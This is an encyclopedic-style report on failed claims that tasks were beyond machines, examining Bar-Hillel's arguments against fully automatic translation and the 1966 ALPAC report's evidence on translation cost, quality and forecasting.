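# Failed predictions that a task was beyond machines, including the 1966 report on machine translation

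## What it means to say that a task cannot be automated

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. In this report, an *automation-proof claim* is a statement that machines will not do a given task, either ever or within a period that the speaker states or implies. Early machines took over physical labour. Electronic computers took over calculation from the 1940s on, and researchers soon tried them on other mental work, including translation, one of the earliest. Some experts said that machines would shortly do almost anything a person can do, while others said that tasks such as translating, playing chess or Go, driving in traffic and creative work would stay with people. Machines have since done many of the tasks that experts had reserved for people.

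Machine translation provides two early examples. The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had organised the field's 1952 conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he wrote that the quality of fully autonomous machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". The US National Academy of Sciences later set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise three government agencies. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), said that "there is no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

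The two sentences look alike but make different claims. Bar-Hillel set no end date and a high standard, the work of a qualified translator. ALPAC spoke only of what people could foresee in 1966, and its standard was lower, English that a reader could use without human editing. If somebody had built a program in 1969 whose raw output was good enough for scientists to work from but well below professional quality, ALPAC would have been wrong and Bar-Hillel's claim would still have stood. If instead no such program appeared until 2016, and one then matched qualified translators, Bar-Hillel was wrong but ALPAC was not.

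### Four kinds of claim

An *in-principle claim* is the claim that no possible machine could do the task. A single machine that does the task, by any method and at any time, refutes it. Failure to build one, however long it lasts, does not prove the claim; that takes a proof or a law of nature. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) still counts impossibility claims as predictions. It gives the conservation of energy as an example, since this law amounts to a forecast that every perpetual motion machine will fail. Claims about machines and mental work seldom have such firm support, and even a proof may cover less than it seems to. The paper also discusses an argument by Bruce Edmonds that no universal intelligence can exist, meaning one that outperforms all others in every circumstance. This argument leaves room for a program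 that does better than any human being in every situation a human being will ever meet.

A *no-known-method claim* is the claim that no method now known could do the task. It is about what is known when the claim is made, so a later invention cannot refute it. Only a method that already existed could, perhaps one in a paper that the forecaster had overlooked. Bar-Hillel made such a claim about the field's beginnings when he said that people had perfect algorithms for arithmetic but that "no such algorithms were in existence for translation". One can hold such a view and be an optimist. Victor Yngve of MIT, whose letter ALPAC printed, thought that the field lacked basic knowledge and that it was "anybody's guess" when somebody would supply it, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. Many more people may think that a task needs a new discovery than think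 it impossible. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews conducted a small poll of 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at least as good as a well-trained person over a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 3.9 per cent thought that nobody can build it, while 52.4 per cent thought that it requires a fundamental discovery.

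A *no-prospect claim* is the claim that one cannot expect success within the foreseeable future. Success within that period refutes it, but "foreseeable" has no fixed length, and one reader may take it as five years and another as twenty. Hardly anyone would take it as fifty, so a success in 2016 does not refute a no-prospect claim made in 1966. Such a claim is also partly about what the evidence of the day allowed people to expect, so even an early success would not prove that the forecaster had reasoned badly. ALPAC conceded that no one could guarantee against a sudden breakthrough but called one "very unlikely". Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging old predictions by the knowledge of their time and setting aside everything that happened afterwards.

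The last kind of claim, a *cost claim*, is that a machine could do the task but not cheaply enough to be worth using. Bar-Hillel gave figures for one. He supposed that a human translator charges £2 for a page of Russian science and that a hundred scientists then read it in six minutes each, which takes ten hours of their time at £1 an hour, for a total of £12. Machine translation costs about the same, but its clumsy English takes twelve minutes to read, so the readers spend twenty hours and the total is £22. Even if the machine translation were free, the total would be £20. On the same figures, though, a free machine translation is cheaper for any page with fewer than twenty readers. A cost claim is refuted when somebody does the task by machine for less, counting everything that the forecaster counted. Yngve expected such claims to be refuted quickly once machine translation was possible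 at all, because computers were improving so fast. Bar-Hillel's claim is harder to refute, because most of the expense is the time spent reading bad English, which cheaper computing does not reduce.

If a task is impossible to automate in principle, then there is also no known method for automating it and no prospect of finding one. But a task can lack a known method, or any prospect of one, without being impossible in principle. If someone builds a machine that does the task thirty years later, this disproves the claim that it was impossible in principle, but the other two claims may still have been true when they were made.

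In practice, forecasters move from one kind of claim to another, sometimes within a page. Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) discusses how a computer might find the right meaning of one ambiguous English word. Bar-Hillel starts with a no-known-method claim, "I know of no program" that could do it. A few lines later he makes an in-principle claim, that "no existing or imaginable program" could, and by the end a no-prospect claim, that high quality translation was "out of the question for the foreseeable future". Later events can refute one of these claims without refuting the others, so readers may be tempted to pick the boldest or mildest wording depending on whether they want the author to be wrong or right. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for the most reasonable version that facts could still refute. This is sound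 advice, though readers could still disagree about which version that is in Bar-Hillel's paper.

### Task, standard and period

To judge whether a claim was right, one needs to know its kind, the task, the *success standard* (the level of performance that counts as doing the task) and the period. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers that covered the last three for translation. The task was to translate most types of text in most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The standard was the performance of a person fluent in both languages "but unskilled at translation". The period came from the respondents, whose combined answers gave an even chance of success within eight years, by 2024.

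Anyone can check a forecast of that form, but a summary can easily distort it. In the same paper's abstract, the forecast is that AI will "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024, with no mention of the unskilled amateur. A machine could match the amateur without refuting Bar-Hillel's claim about qualified translators.

Surveys of the far future have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that performs at least as well as the typical person in most professions. Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition for the same term: unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They noted that the looser definition should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. The two surveys' dates are forecasts of different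 events, so comparing them without the definitions is misleading.

Bar-Hillel attacked the goal of *fully automatic high quality translation* (FAHQT), which meant output as good as a qualified human translator's, with no human editing. In a passage reproduced in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Lehmann and Stachowitz, 1971), he explained that by 100 per cent quality he meant the work of an average human translator, occasional mistakes included, and not "some heavenly ideal of perfection". The participants in that study, which the US Air Force commissioned, could not agree on what "high quality" meant, and the final report made standards depend on particular users and purposes. One participant, the linguist John Lyons, wrote in *The Feasibility of High Quality Machine Translation* that a thing must be possible before it can be feasible, and that nobody can say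 whether high quality translation is possible without first deciding what high quality is. He was no more hopeful than Bar-Hillel had been about a system that never fails on texts of widely varying content and style, but he did not rule out success for scientific texts at a "lower, but perhaps tolerable, degree of accuracy".

Whether a prediction failed can depend on which people the machine is compared with. Suppose a forecaster writes in 1980 that no machine will grade apples as well as people do before 2000. In 1998 a packing house installs a machine with a camera that grades 94 percent of apples correctly. The average sorter on the line grades 92 percent correctly, and the best inspector in the district 98 percent. If "as well as people do" means as well as the average sorter, the prediction failed. If it means as well as the best inspector, the prediction was correct, provided no machine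 matched the inspector before 2000. The forecaster's critics and friends are likely to choose the standard that suits them, so the standard has to come from what he wrote in 1980. If his words leave it open, nobody can score the prediction, and it is better to say so than to pick a standard for him.

Some forecasters add a *stated exception*, a condition under which the prediction would not hold. Just before his "never", Bar-Hillel reported the view that machine translation had reached an impasse and was unlikely to leave it "without a radical change in the whole approach". It is not quite clear from his wording whether that condition also applies to the "never". If it does, later success by radically different means would not prove his prediction wrong.

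### Tasks and occupations

An occupation consists of many tasks, and a machine can take over one of them without eliminating the job. At the US Air Force's translation centre in the 1960s, as ALPAC described it, a computer turned Russian papers into rough English and people then did *post-editing*, the correction of machine output before anyone uses it. A machine can also eliminate a job without doing the task as well as a person. On Bar-Hillel's figures, a free but clumsy machine translation is better value than a human one for a page with fewer than twenty readers, so a translator who depends on such pages for income could lose the work to a machine that translates far worse. The prediction that machines will not match translators could therefore be correct even as translators lose their jobs.

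AI researchers' forecasts also differ depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. Grace and colleagues asked most of their respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave an even chance within 45 years. They asked a smaller group the same question about every occupation, and those answers gave an even chance within 122 years. This is odd, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do the tasks that make up any occupation.

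In the later round of the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the researchers told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore job requirements that only a human can meet, such as acceptance on a jury. The forecasts still put an even chance of automating all occupations at 2116, compared with 2047 for all tasks, so laws, customs and employers' slowness to adopt machines probably do not explain the gap. In the latest round, with answers from December 2024, the two dates were 2098 and 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers do not know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording may contribute. Until the gap is explained, a forecast date for an occupation is poor evidence about when machines will do the tasks in it.

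### Rules and learning

People's reasons for claiming that a task could not be automated often depended on how they pictured the machine. In a *rule-based system*, people write down the knowledge needed for the task as explicit rules, and the program applies them. The translation programs that ALPAC examined looked up Russian words in a stored dictionary and used rules of grammar to arrange the English. The Russian word *luk* can mean an onion or a bow. ALPAC printed the output of four programs for the same article on space biology, and in a list of seeds two of them gave "onion/bow" between the peas and the pine, evidently because they had no rule for choosing between the meanings. The other two left the word in Russian. A programmer can add a rule that *luk* means an onion when it appears among plants, but will need another rule for a text about an archer in an orchard. The method depends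 on people being able to state what they know in enough detail for a machine to follow.

In a *learning system*, people write a procedure for learning, and the program uses it to set its own parameters, the numbers that determine its output for each input. For translation, the examples can be texts that exist in two languages. The program translates a sentence, and the procedure measures how far the result is from the human version and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a great many repetitions, the program can handle sentences that were not among its examples. In a game, trial and error can replace examples. The program plays against itself, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to favour moves that led to wins. Grace and colleagues gave their respondents an estimate that AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, had played a hundred million games against itself,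 while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The method can therefore require far more practice than a person needs, but nobody has to write the rule about onions and bows. The founders of artificial intelligence had allowed for this in their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which Armstrong and colleagues quote. They conjectured that every aspect of learning, or any other feature of intelligence, could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Someone who can describe learning that precisely may not need to describe translation. Bar-Hillel knew of proposals to translate with machines that learn, but in 1962 he thought them premature at best and fantasy at worst.

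## What the 1966 report on machine translation said

When ALPAC first met in April 1964, US government agencies had been funding research on machine translation for about ten years. Many of the hopes behind that spending dated from 7 January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University held a public demonstration in New York of an IBM 701 computer translating Russian sentences into English.

Leon Dostert of Georgetown, who had gone to Bar-Hillel's 1952 conference as a sceptic, called for a demonstration that machine translation was feasible, because the field needed one to attract research money (Hutchins, 2001, *Machine translation over fifty years*). Peter Sheridan of IBM and Paul Garvin of Georgetown then built a program with a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules, and tried it on 49 carefully chosen sentences. It produced good plain English, such as "TNT is produced from coal".

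IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) called the computer an electronic "brain" and noted that the operator who punched the Russian onto cards did not understand a word of it. In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Dostert warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one, but he thought that within five years, perhaps three, machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages. According to Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, the demonstration led people to expect high quality automatic translation in the near future. It had little scientific value, in his view, but it impressed sponsors enough to start large-scale funding.

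### The committee and its question

In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the director of the National Science Foundation, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise the sponsors of machine translation research. He made the request on behalf of his own agency, the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. The other members were the psychologist John B. Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett (who resigned in December 1964), the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, describes Hays and Oettinger as disillusioned with the field's progress by then. The committee heard witnesses at four meetings and submitted its report in August 1965. The report appeared in November 1966.

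ALPAC decided that the government could justify funding such research if it was good science relevant to an agency's mission, or if it clearly promised early savings, better performance or an answer to a practical need. The members thought the government had spent most of the money for practical reasons, so they studied translators and their customers before computers. They argued that translators were plentiful, that raw machine output was hard to read, and that correcting it cost more than hiring a translator. They therefore saw no practical gain from machine translation in the foreseeable future.

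### Supply and demand

The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to specialists translating part-time at home, had about 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 of them in an average month. It could have doubled its output immediately with slightly more office staff. In Washington, about 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service, which had no open requests for full-time translators.

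ALPAC also followed up some evidence on the other side. Forty-five information centres, most of them in government, had told a House of Representatives committee that a lack of translators had limited their work. ALPAC wrote to them again to ask why, and 25 replied. Nine said clearly that they had been short of translators. Only one of the nine attributed this to a lack of qualified people, while seven attributed it to a lack of authorised posts, which research on computers would not have provided.

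The committee also doubted that the country needed more translation. About three quarters of the papers in a sample from *Physics Abstracts* were already in English, and several studies suggested that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. No intelligence agency was asking for more money for human translation. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the industry employed fewer than 5,000 people, including part-time workers. The committee was "puzzled" that anyone would spend large sums on mechanising a small and depressed trade.

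All this is good evidence about demand at 1964 prices, but weaker evidence about what people would have wanted if translation had become very cheap. The one relevant fact in the report suggests they would have wanted more. The government held foreign currency from sales of surplus crops and used it to pay for translations in Israel, Poland and Yugoslavia. Demand for these was five times what the programme could supply. ALPAC dismissed this on the grounds that "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". That is no doubt true, but it would also have applied to translation if a machine could have done it well at almost no cost.

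Hutchins objects mainly that the committee considered only the needs of US agencies and scientists reading Russian. He notes that Canada's bicultural policy created more demand for translation between English and French than the market could meet, and the European Community needed technical and legal documents in all its languages. This criticism is fair, though the committee's scope was slightly wider than he says. Its finding about the supply of translators also covered translation into English from other languages, and it reported that JPRS could handle two and a half times the existing demand for Chinese. It did not survey the need for translation out of English, or between French and German. Three US agencies had asked for the advice, so one can hardly blame the committee for answering them, but its finding of "no need" applies only to the US government.

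A lack of need for machine translation could be a reason not to fund the research, but it would not show that machines could not translate. The committee considered need only in judging whether to fund the research, and said its attitude might have been different if there had been "some pressing need".

### How good the output was

ALPAC's standard for machine translation was useful text without human editing. By that standard, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine. The Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, but had to resort to post-editing. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which ran the translation centre described earlier, also relied on post-editors.

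The committee had two sets of measurements to show how much worse readers did with unedited machine output. The American Institutes for Research had tested readers on three English versions of the same Russian documents: raw output from the Air Force system, the same output after post-editing, and an ordinary human translation. The table gives the results for the two machine versions relative to the human one.

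| Compared with a human translation | Physics, raw | Physics, post-edited | Earth sciences, raw | Earth sciences, post-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% lower | 3% lower | 16% lower | 5% lower |
| Reading speed | 21% slower | 11% slower | 21% slower | 11% slower |
| Comprehension | 29% lower | 13% lower | 25% lower | 23% lower |

A physicist who read the raw machine output therefore understood about 70% as much as a colleague who read a human translation, and took longer to read it. Post-editing recovered more than half of the lost comprehension in physics but hardly any in the earth sciences.

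Carroll ran the other study for the committee. He took four passages from the Russian book *Machine and Thought*, chose 36 sentences at random from each, and collected six English translations of them, three by people and three by machines. His raters were 18 Harvard undergraduates with a good background in science and no Russian, and 18 English speakers who read scientific Russian well. Each rater judged all 144 sentences but saw only one translation of each. The raters knew that machines had made some of the translations, but not which ones.

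The raters used two scales. The first measured intelligibility, from 1 for a "hopelessly unintelligible" sentence to 9 for one that reads like ordinary text. The second measured fidelity indirectly. After studying the translated sentence, the rater read the original, or a careful translation of it if he had no Russian, and judged how much he learned from it that he had not already gathered. A high score meant that the translation had left out or distorted a lot. Carroll also had the raters time themselves with stopwatches.

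The students gave the three human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility, and the three machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. The translations ranked in almost the same order on fidelity and reading time. Scores for individual sentences overlapped, with the best machine sentences scoring higher than the worst human ones. The human translation that scored 8.21 had been dictated quickly, but its score did not differ significantly from the 8.30 of the carefully prepared published translation. This also counted against machines, because a customer who wanted a fast, rough translation could get one from a person.

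The machine translations scored near the middle of the scale. Carroll described a 5 as a sentence whose general idea becomes clear "only after considerable study", after which the reader is fairly confident that he understands it. Whether such a text is useful depends on the reader and on what else he can get. The committee knew of two attempts to give analysts unedited machine translations, both unsatisfactory. But the Georgetown group had installed its system at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where François Kertesz helped to run technical information. Soon after the report came out, Kertesz said that 16 to 20 scientists there had regularly used unedited translations over the previous two years and were satisfied, mainly because they got them sooner. Their satisfaction does not overturn Carroll's results, but it suggests that the committee set a rather high standard for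 "useful".

ALPAC also invited readers to compare its four samples of recent output with the 1954 sentences, which were easier to read. Hutchins calls this comparison perhaps a major flaw. The 1954 program only had to handle sentences that its makers had selected for it. The later ones had to translate a scientific article without anyone first adding its vocabulary to their dictionaries, and two of the four were still experimental. The comparison is therefore worthless as a measure of progress between 1954 and 1964. However, the committee did say that the early sentences were simple or selected, and it correctly argued that they had been "deceptively encouraging". The criticism also does not apply to the reading test, because that test used the Air Force system, which was in daily operation.

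### What it cost

Post-editing could make the output acceptable, so the committee asked whether post-edited machine translation was cheaper than human translation. At the Air Force facility, it cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, which was less than translation by the facility's own staff ($40) but more than translation by outside contractors ($33) or JPRS ($16).

The last figure needs correcting, because JPRS charged by the English word and an English translation has about 1.35 words for each Russian one. JPRS's price was therefore $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, or 60 per cent of the Air Force's price. The committee made this conversion in one appendix but not in the main text, and in another appendix it said that JPRS could do the work for less than half the Air Force's price. However, the Air Force's $36 left out overhead and the cost of the equipment, while the prices of JPRS and the contractors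 included their overhead. Machine translation did cost more, but how much more is uncertain.

Faster computers would not have helped much, because post-editing made up 31 per cent of the $36 cost and assembling the pages with their figures and equations another 40 per cent. The process was also slow, taking 109 days for the average document, while JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days.

The cheapest option was to leave out the editor, and here the committee used a formula. The saving from raw machine output, in dollars per 1,000 words, is

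S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is what an hour of a reader's time costs his employer, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours that one reader needs for each version. ALPAC put the human translation at $21.60, the machine's at $7.63 and the reader's time at $10 an hour. From Carroll's study it took it that raw output needs twice as long to read, 0.16 hours instead of 0.08. Each reader then costs an extra 80 cents, and the saving of $13.97 is gone once there are 18 readers. This is close to the limit of twenty that follows from Bar-Hillel's invented figures, and he too had assumed that reading time doubles.

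The result depends heavily on that assumption. The reading test had found readers only 21 per cent slower. With that figure in the formula, raw output stays cheaper until there are between 65 and 85 readers, depending on whether "slower" refers to time or speed. The committee could still have replied that one agency sent out most of its translations in 175 copies, and that the formula leaves out the cost of misunderstanding. But the committee had two measurements of reading speed and based its calculation on the one less favorable to machine translation.

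It also commissioned a small experiment on post-editing, in which 23 translators translated one passage from *Machine and Thought* and corrected a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. The four fastest translators produced 34 per cent less when post-editing, while the four slowest produced 37 per cent more. Eight people found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier and six found no difference. Hutchins complains that the main text passed over this even split and quoted at length a physicist who had hated the work. His complaint is reasonable, although the main text also mentioned Air Force figures according to which post-editing was faster than translating.

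The evidence that JPRS translations were better as well as cheaper was thin. Seven editors ranked five texts from JPRS and five from the Air Force, and generally preferred those from JPRS. But one of the Air Force texts was a rough human draft, which nearly all the editors ranked last, and by Carroll's own calculation, the difference between the two sets was not statistically significant. The committee still called the JPRS translations "superior" in its main text.

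These faults do not make a case for machine translation. That would require evidence that post-edited output was clearly cheaper, faster or better than what JPRS supplied, and nothing in the figures suggests that it was.

### What the committee predicted

ALPAC found no present gain from machine translation, and its forecast was the no-prospect claim quoted at the start of this report. It called quick success "very unlikely" but did not rule it out. It gave no date and did not say that the task was impossible.

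The committee gave its grounds for the forecast briefly. It noted that ten years of work had not produced a system that could do without editors. J.C.R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin of the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, who had helped to build the 1954 program, both told the committee that they would not advise their companies to set up a machine translation service. The committee also quoted a 1964 paper by Victor Yngve, who ran the project at MIT. He wrote that the field had come up against "a semantic barrier" and that translation would be adequate only when the machine could "understand" the text. Bar-Hillel had already argued something similar, but the committee did not build an argument of its own on this point. It reasoned mainly from the slow progress of the methods then in use, which was a sensible basis for a forecast over a few years but very weak evidence about what other methods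 might do in fifty.

In a letter Pierce had requested, Yngve agreed with the committee that machine translation was useless without post-editing, and slow and probably uneconomical with it, but he still expected full automation one day. The committee printed the letter to support its view of machine translation at the time, and neither endorsed nor disputed his view of the distant future.

Some critics of the report predicted when freely usable machine translation would be available. R. Ross Macdonald, the director of the Georgetown project, said after publication that it would be within four or five years. He also objected that the committee had not talked to his group, and its list of witnesses includes nobody who was then at Georgetown. The omission was serious because the report used Georgetown's 1962 trial as its first piece of evidence.

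The National Academy of Sciences' *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, an earlier draft of the 1966 report that Pierce dated 4 May 1965, already contains the phrases "very unlikely" and "predictable prospect", but has only a note to fill in recent examples where the samples would go. The members probably reached their conclusion before looking for samples, but they already had other evidence, since all four hearings were over and the draft refers to Carroll's experiment. In the draft Pierce also declined to agree with a commentator who had called the earliest workers "charlatans and crooks", a remark that he or his colleagues later cut.

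The committee's recommendations were milder than its reputation suggests. It supported continuing research "in the name of science", provided nobody justified this by promising better practical translation soon. It recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, explicitly including "experiments in translation, with machine aids or without". It also recommended work on making human translation faster, cheaper and easier to evaluate. It had been impressed by a German armed forces agency in Mannheim, where a computer printed a list of the technical terms in each document with their German equivalents. In a trial there, translators without the list needed on average 66 per cent more time than translators with it.

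Pierce asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for the scientific part, to be spent on four or five centres. The committee calculated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years, or $2 million a year. Pierce was asking for more than the field had been getting, though for a different purpose.

### What happened to the money

Hutchins disputes the $20 million figure and puts spending on American machine translation research at nearer $12 million or $13 million. The $20 million includes $59,000 for the committee itself, about $35,000 for conferences, about $101,000 for a group in Cambridge, England, and nearly $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation. It also includes $11.9 million from the armed forces with no list of recipients, and Hutchins thinks perhaps two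 thirds of the Air Force's share went on developing computer equipment. The committee had warned that other estimates were possible, and the figure in the National Academy of Sciences draft was $15 million. The lower estimate does not change the argument much, because even $12 million was about what the government spent on translation in a year, and Hutchins agrees that the return on it was poor.

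Funding had started to fall before the committee met. Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964, then fell again. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and the one at Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Some work continued after 1966. Wayne State University's project lasted until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975, and the Air Force ran its system until 1970, when it switched to a newer one.

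Hutchins holds that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years, and that for years afterwards people preferred to keep quiet about an interest in machine translation. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway, since many projects had already closed. A forecast that discourages research is also hard to test, because it may cause some of the lack of progress that follows. Work continued in Canada, Europe and Japan, so the results there provide some check.

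### From forecast to verdict

In July 1966 Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy, explained in a letter that he was passing on Pierce's budget for computational linguistics because of a fear that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for that field as well as for machine translation. The letter appeared at the front of the report but seems to have done little good. According to Hutchins, researchers in information retrieval (the study of how to find documents) lost all interest in both machine translation and computational linguistics.

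According to Hutchins, the public concluded that machine translation was "hopeless". The report's statement was about the foreseeable future, but a reader who remembered "no prospect" and forgot "immediate or predictable" would be left with something close to a claim that machine translation was impossible in principle. Bar-Hillel had made such a claim six years earlier, which may be partly why people attributed one to the committee.

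Even Hutchins, who went back to the text to correct such errors, simplifies it in places. In his 2001 history, he writes that the committee found machine translation "twice as expensive as human translation". This roughly matches the comparison with JPRS before the units are converted, but it leaves out the Air Force's own translators, who cost more than the machine. His 1996 article lists the final recommendations as nine items on improving translation, omitting the recommendation before them on the same page, which was for computational linguistics and experiments in translation.

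## The argument that language needs knowledge of the world

ALPAC judged the prospects of machine translation mainly by ten years of slow progress. Bar-Hillel had a reason for pessimism that did not depend on the pace of research. He argued that translators rely on facts about the world that are in no dictionary or grammar, and that nobody could give a computer enough of these facts. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he called this "an almost full-fledged demonstration" that fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". The demonstration is in an appendix to that survey, and its core takes about a page.

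### The box in the pen

In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Someone translating the sentence into French has to choose between them, because French uses *stylo* for the writing tool and *parc* for the enclosure. Anyone who knows English well will choose the enclosure without thinking about it.

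Bar-Hillel argued that readers can do this because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, adds that readers also need a rule of inference, that a thing is normally smaller than whatever contains it. Grammar does not help, since the sentence has the same structure on either reading.

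Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had hoped that seeing enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would be enough to decide what it means. Bar-Hillel (1951), in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, reported an encouraging study by Abraham Kaplan in which two words on each side were enough to bring a word's ambiguity close to its minimum. By 1960 Bar-Hillel thought that Weaver had made a mistake. He argued that a whole book may settle the meaning of a word, but only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to it. He also gave the sentences "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that treats "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means the writing tool will get the first right and the second wrong.

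When Bar-Hillel put his example sentence to colleagues, they first asked why the machine couldn't be given the missing knowledge. He replied that a fix for this one sentence would fail on the next example, so the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them rather than keeping them all in memory. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as a person would.

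Most of this argument has held up. A translator has to choose a sense for "pen", the choice depends on the sizes of boxes and playpens, and nobody has written an encyclopedia that lets a machine make all such choices. The best-known attempt to write down common sense, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, began in 1984. Its staff entered millions of facts and rules over the following decades, but nobody has used them to build a good general translator.

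The conclusion follows, however, only if people have to put the knowledge into the machine. Bar-Hillel assumed that in the demonstration without arguing for it. This was the premise that failed, because learning systems later picked up much of the necessary knowledge from ordinary text.

### The last few per cent

Bar-Hillel did not know how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and he admitted that a whole scientific article might not contain any. But he argued that as long as they sometimes occur, anyone who promises the quality of a qualified translator will have to employ a post-editor. Macklovitch calls the narrower reading of this argument "a logically impeccable demonstration", since a single ambiguity that needs a human to resolve it makes the process less than fully automatic.

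Bar-Hillel's conclusion goes too far, because his own standard was the average qualified translator, who makes mistakes. A machine that mistranslated one word like "pen" every hundred pages, but otherwise made fewer mistakes than a person, could still match the translator on average, and Bar-Hillel wrote that he was "comparing averages only". His demonstration therefore depends on how common and how damaging such sentences are, and he had said that he had no idea how common they were. He also offered, once the details of a rival program at Georgetown were public, to find within a week a sentence from a chemistry text that it would get wrong or leave ambiguous. He would probably have succeeded, but one bad sentence does not show that a program is worse than a translator on average.

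Bar-Hillel had a better argument about effort. By his count, a Russian sentence of twenty words, many of which have several possible English equivalents, allows a few tens of thousands of combinations. If a program settles every word except four, and each of these has three possible renderings, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations are left. The program has then eliminated more than 99 per cent of the combinations, and its makers may feel that they have almost finished, but a fifth of the words are still undecided, and they are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel estimated that the best methods of the day left five or six such words in an average sentence from a scientific article.

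He called this mistake the "80% fallacy", a term he took from the linguist William Bull and two colleagues. He wrote that the last 20 per cent of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80, with "a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". Rule-based systems bore out the first part, because each rare case needed its own rule. He gave no argument for the second part. He also measured effort by what people have to do for each remaining case, whereas a learning system applies the same procedure to common and rare cases.

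Other researchers found the critique convincing. In *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation*, Oettinger (1963) agreed with its "main outlines" and reported that nobody had solved the problem of choosing a word's translation from its context. He joined ALPAC the following year.

### Statistics and machines that learn

In 1951 Bar-Hillel had named two ways a machine might resolve ambiguities of meaning. It could use counts of how often words follow one another in pairs, triples and longer sequences, or it could have a "learning" organ. He thought neither was feasible at the time. The pairs of German words alone would probably number in the billions, and engineers had hardly begun to build machines that learn. By 1962 he had rejected both ideas, which later turned out to be sound.

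In his 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel warned against overestimating statistics, which he regarded as a leftover from the years when many people expected the statistical theory of communication to solve most problems of language. He thought a machine should never choose a translation "on purely frequential reasons", even if the frequencies were reliable. Some groups proposed to print the most frequent English equivalent whenever their rules could not decide. The output would be smooth and about 95 per cent correct, but readers could not tell which sentences were wrong. Bar-Hillel preferred a program that printed all the possibilities and left the choice to a post-editor. This is a good argument against choosing the most frequent meaning regardless of context, which would translate "pen" as a writing pen even where it meant a playpen, but it is much weaker against using frequencies that depend on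 context, such as how often each kind of pen has a box in it.

At first he made an explicit exception for machines that learn. In a paper for a conference in Paris, Bar Hillel (1959) listed "machines that will learn to translate" among the basic problems worth working on. In a survey a year later, he expected Yngve's group at MIT to end up studying such machines if it kept full automation as its goal. He did not believe that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" would ever produce consistently good translations. This is hard to reconcile with the demonstration in the same survey, which rules out every "imaginable program" and makes no exception for programs that learn.

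In April 1962 Bar-Hillel called speculation about learning machines premature at best. By July he had reached "more radical conclusions". In his lecture "Why machines won't learn to translate well", he explained that he had earlier declined to evaluate the possibility but now considered translation by learning "still-born" (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

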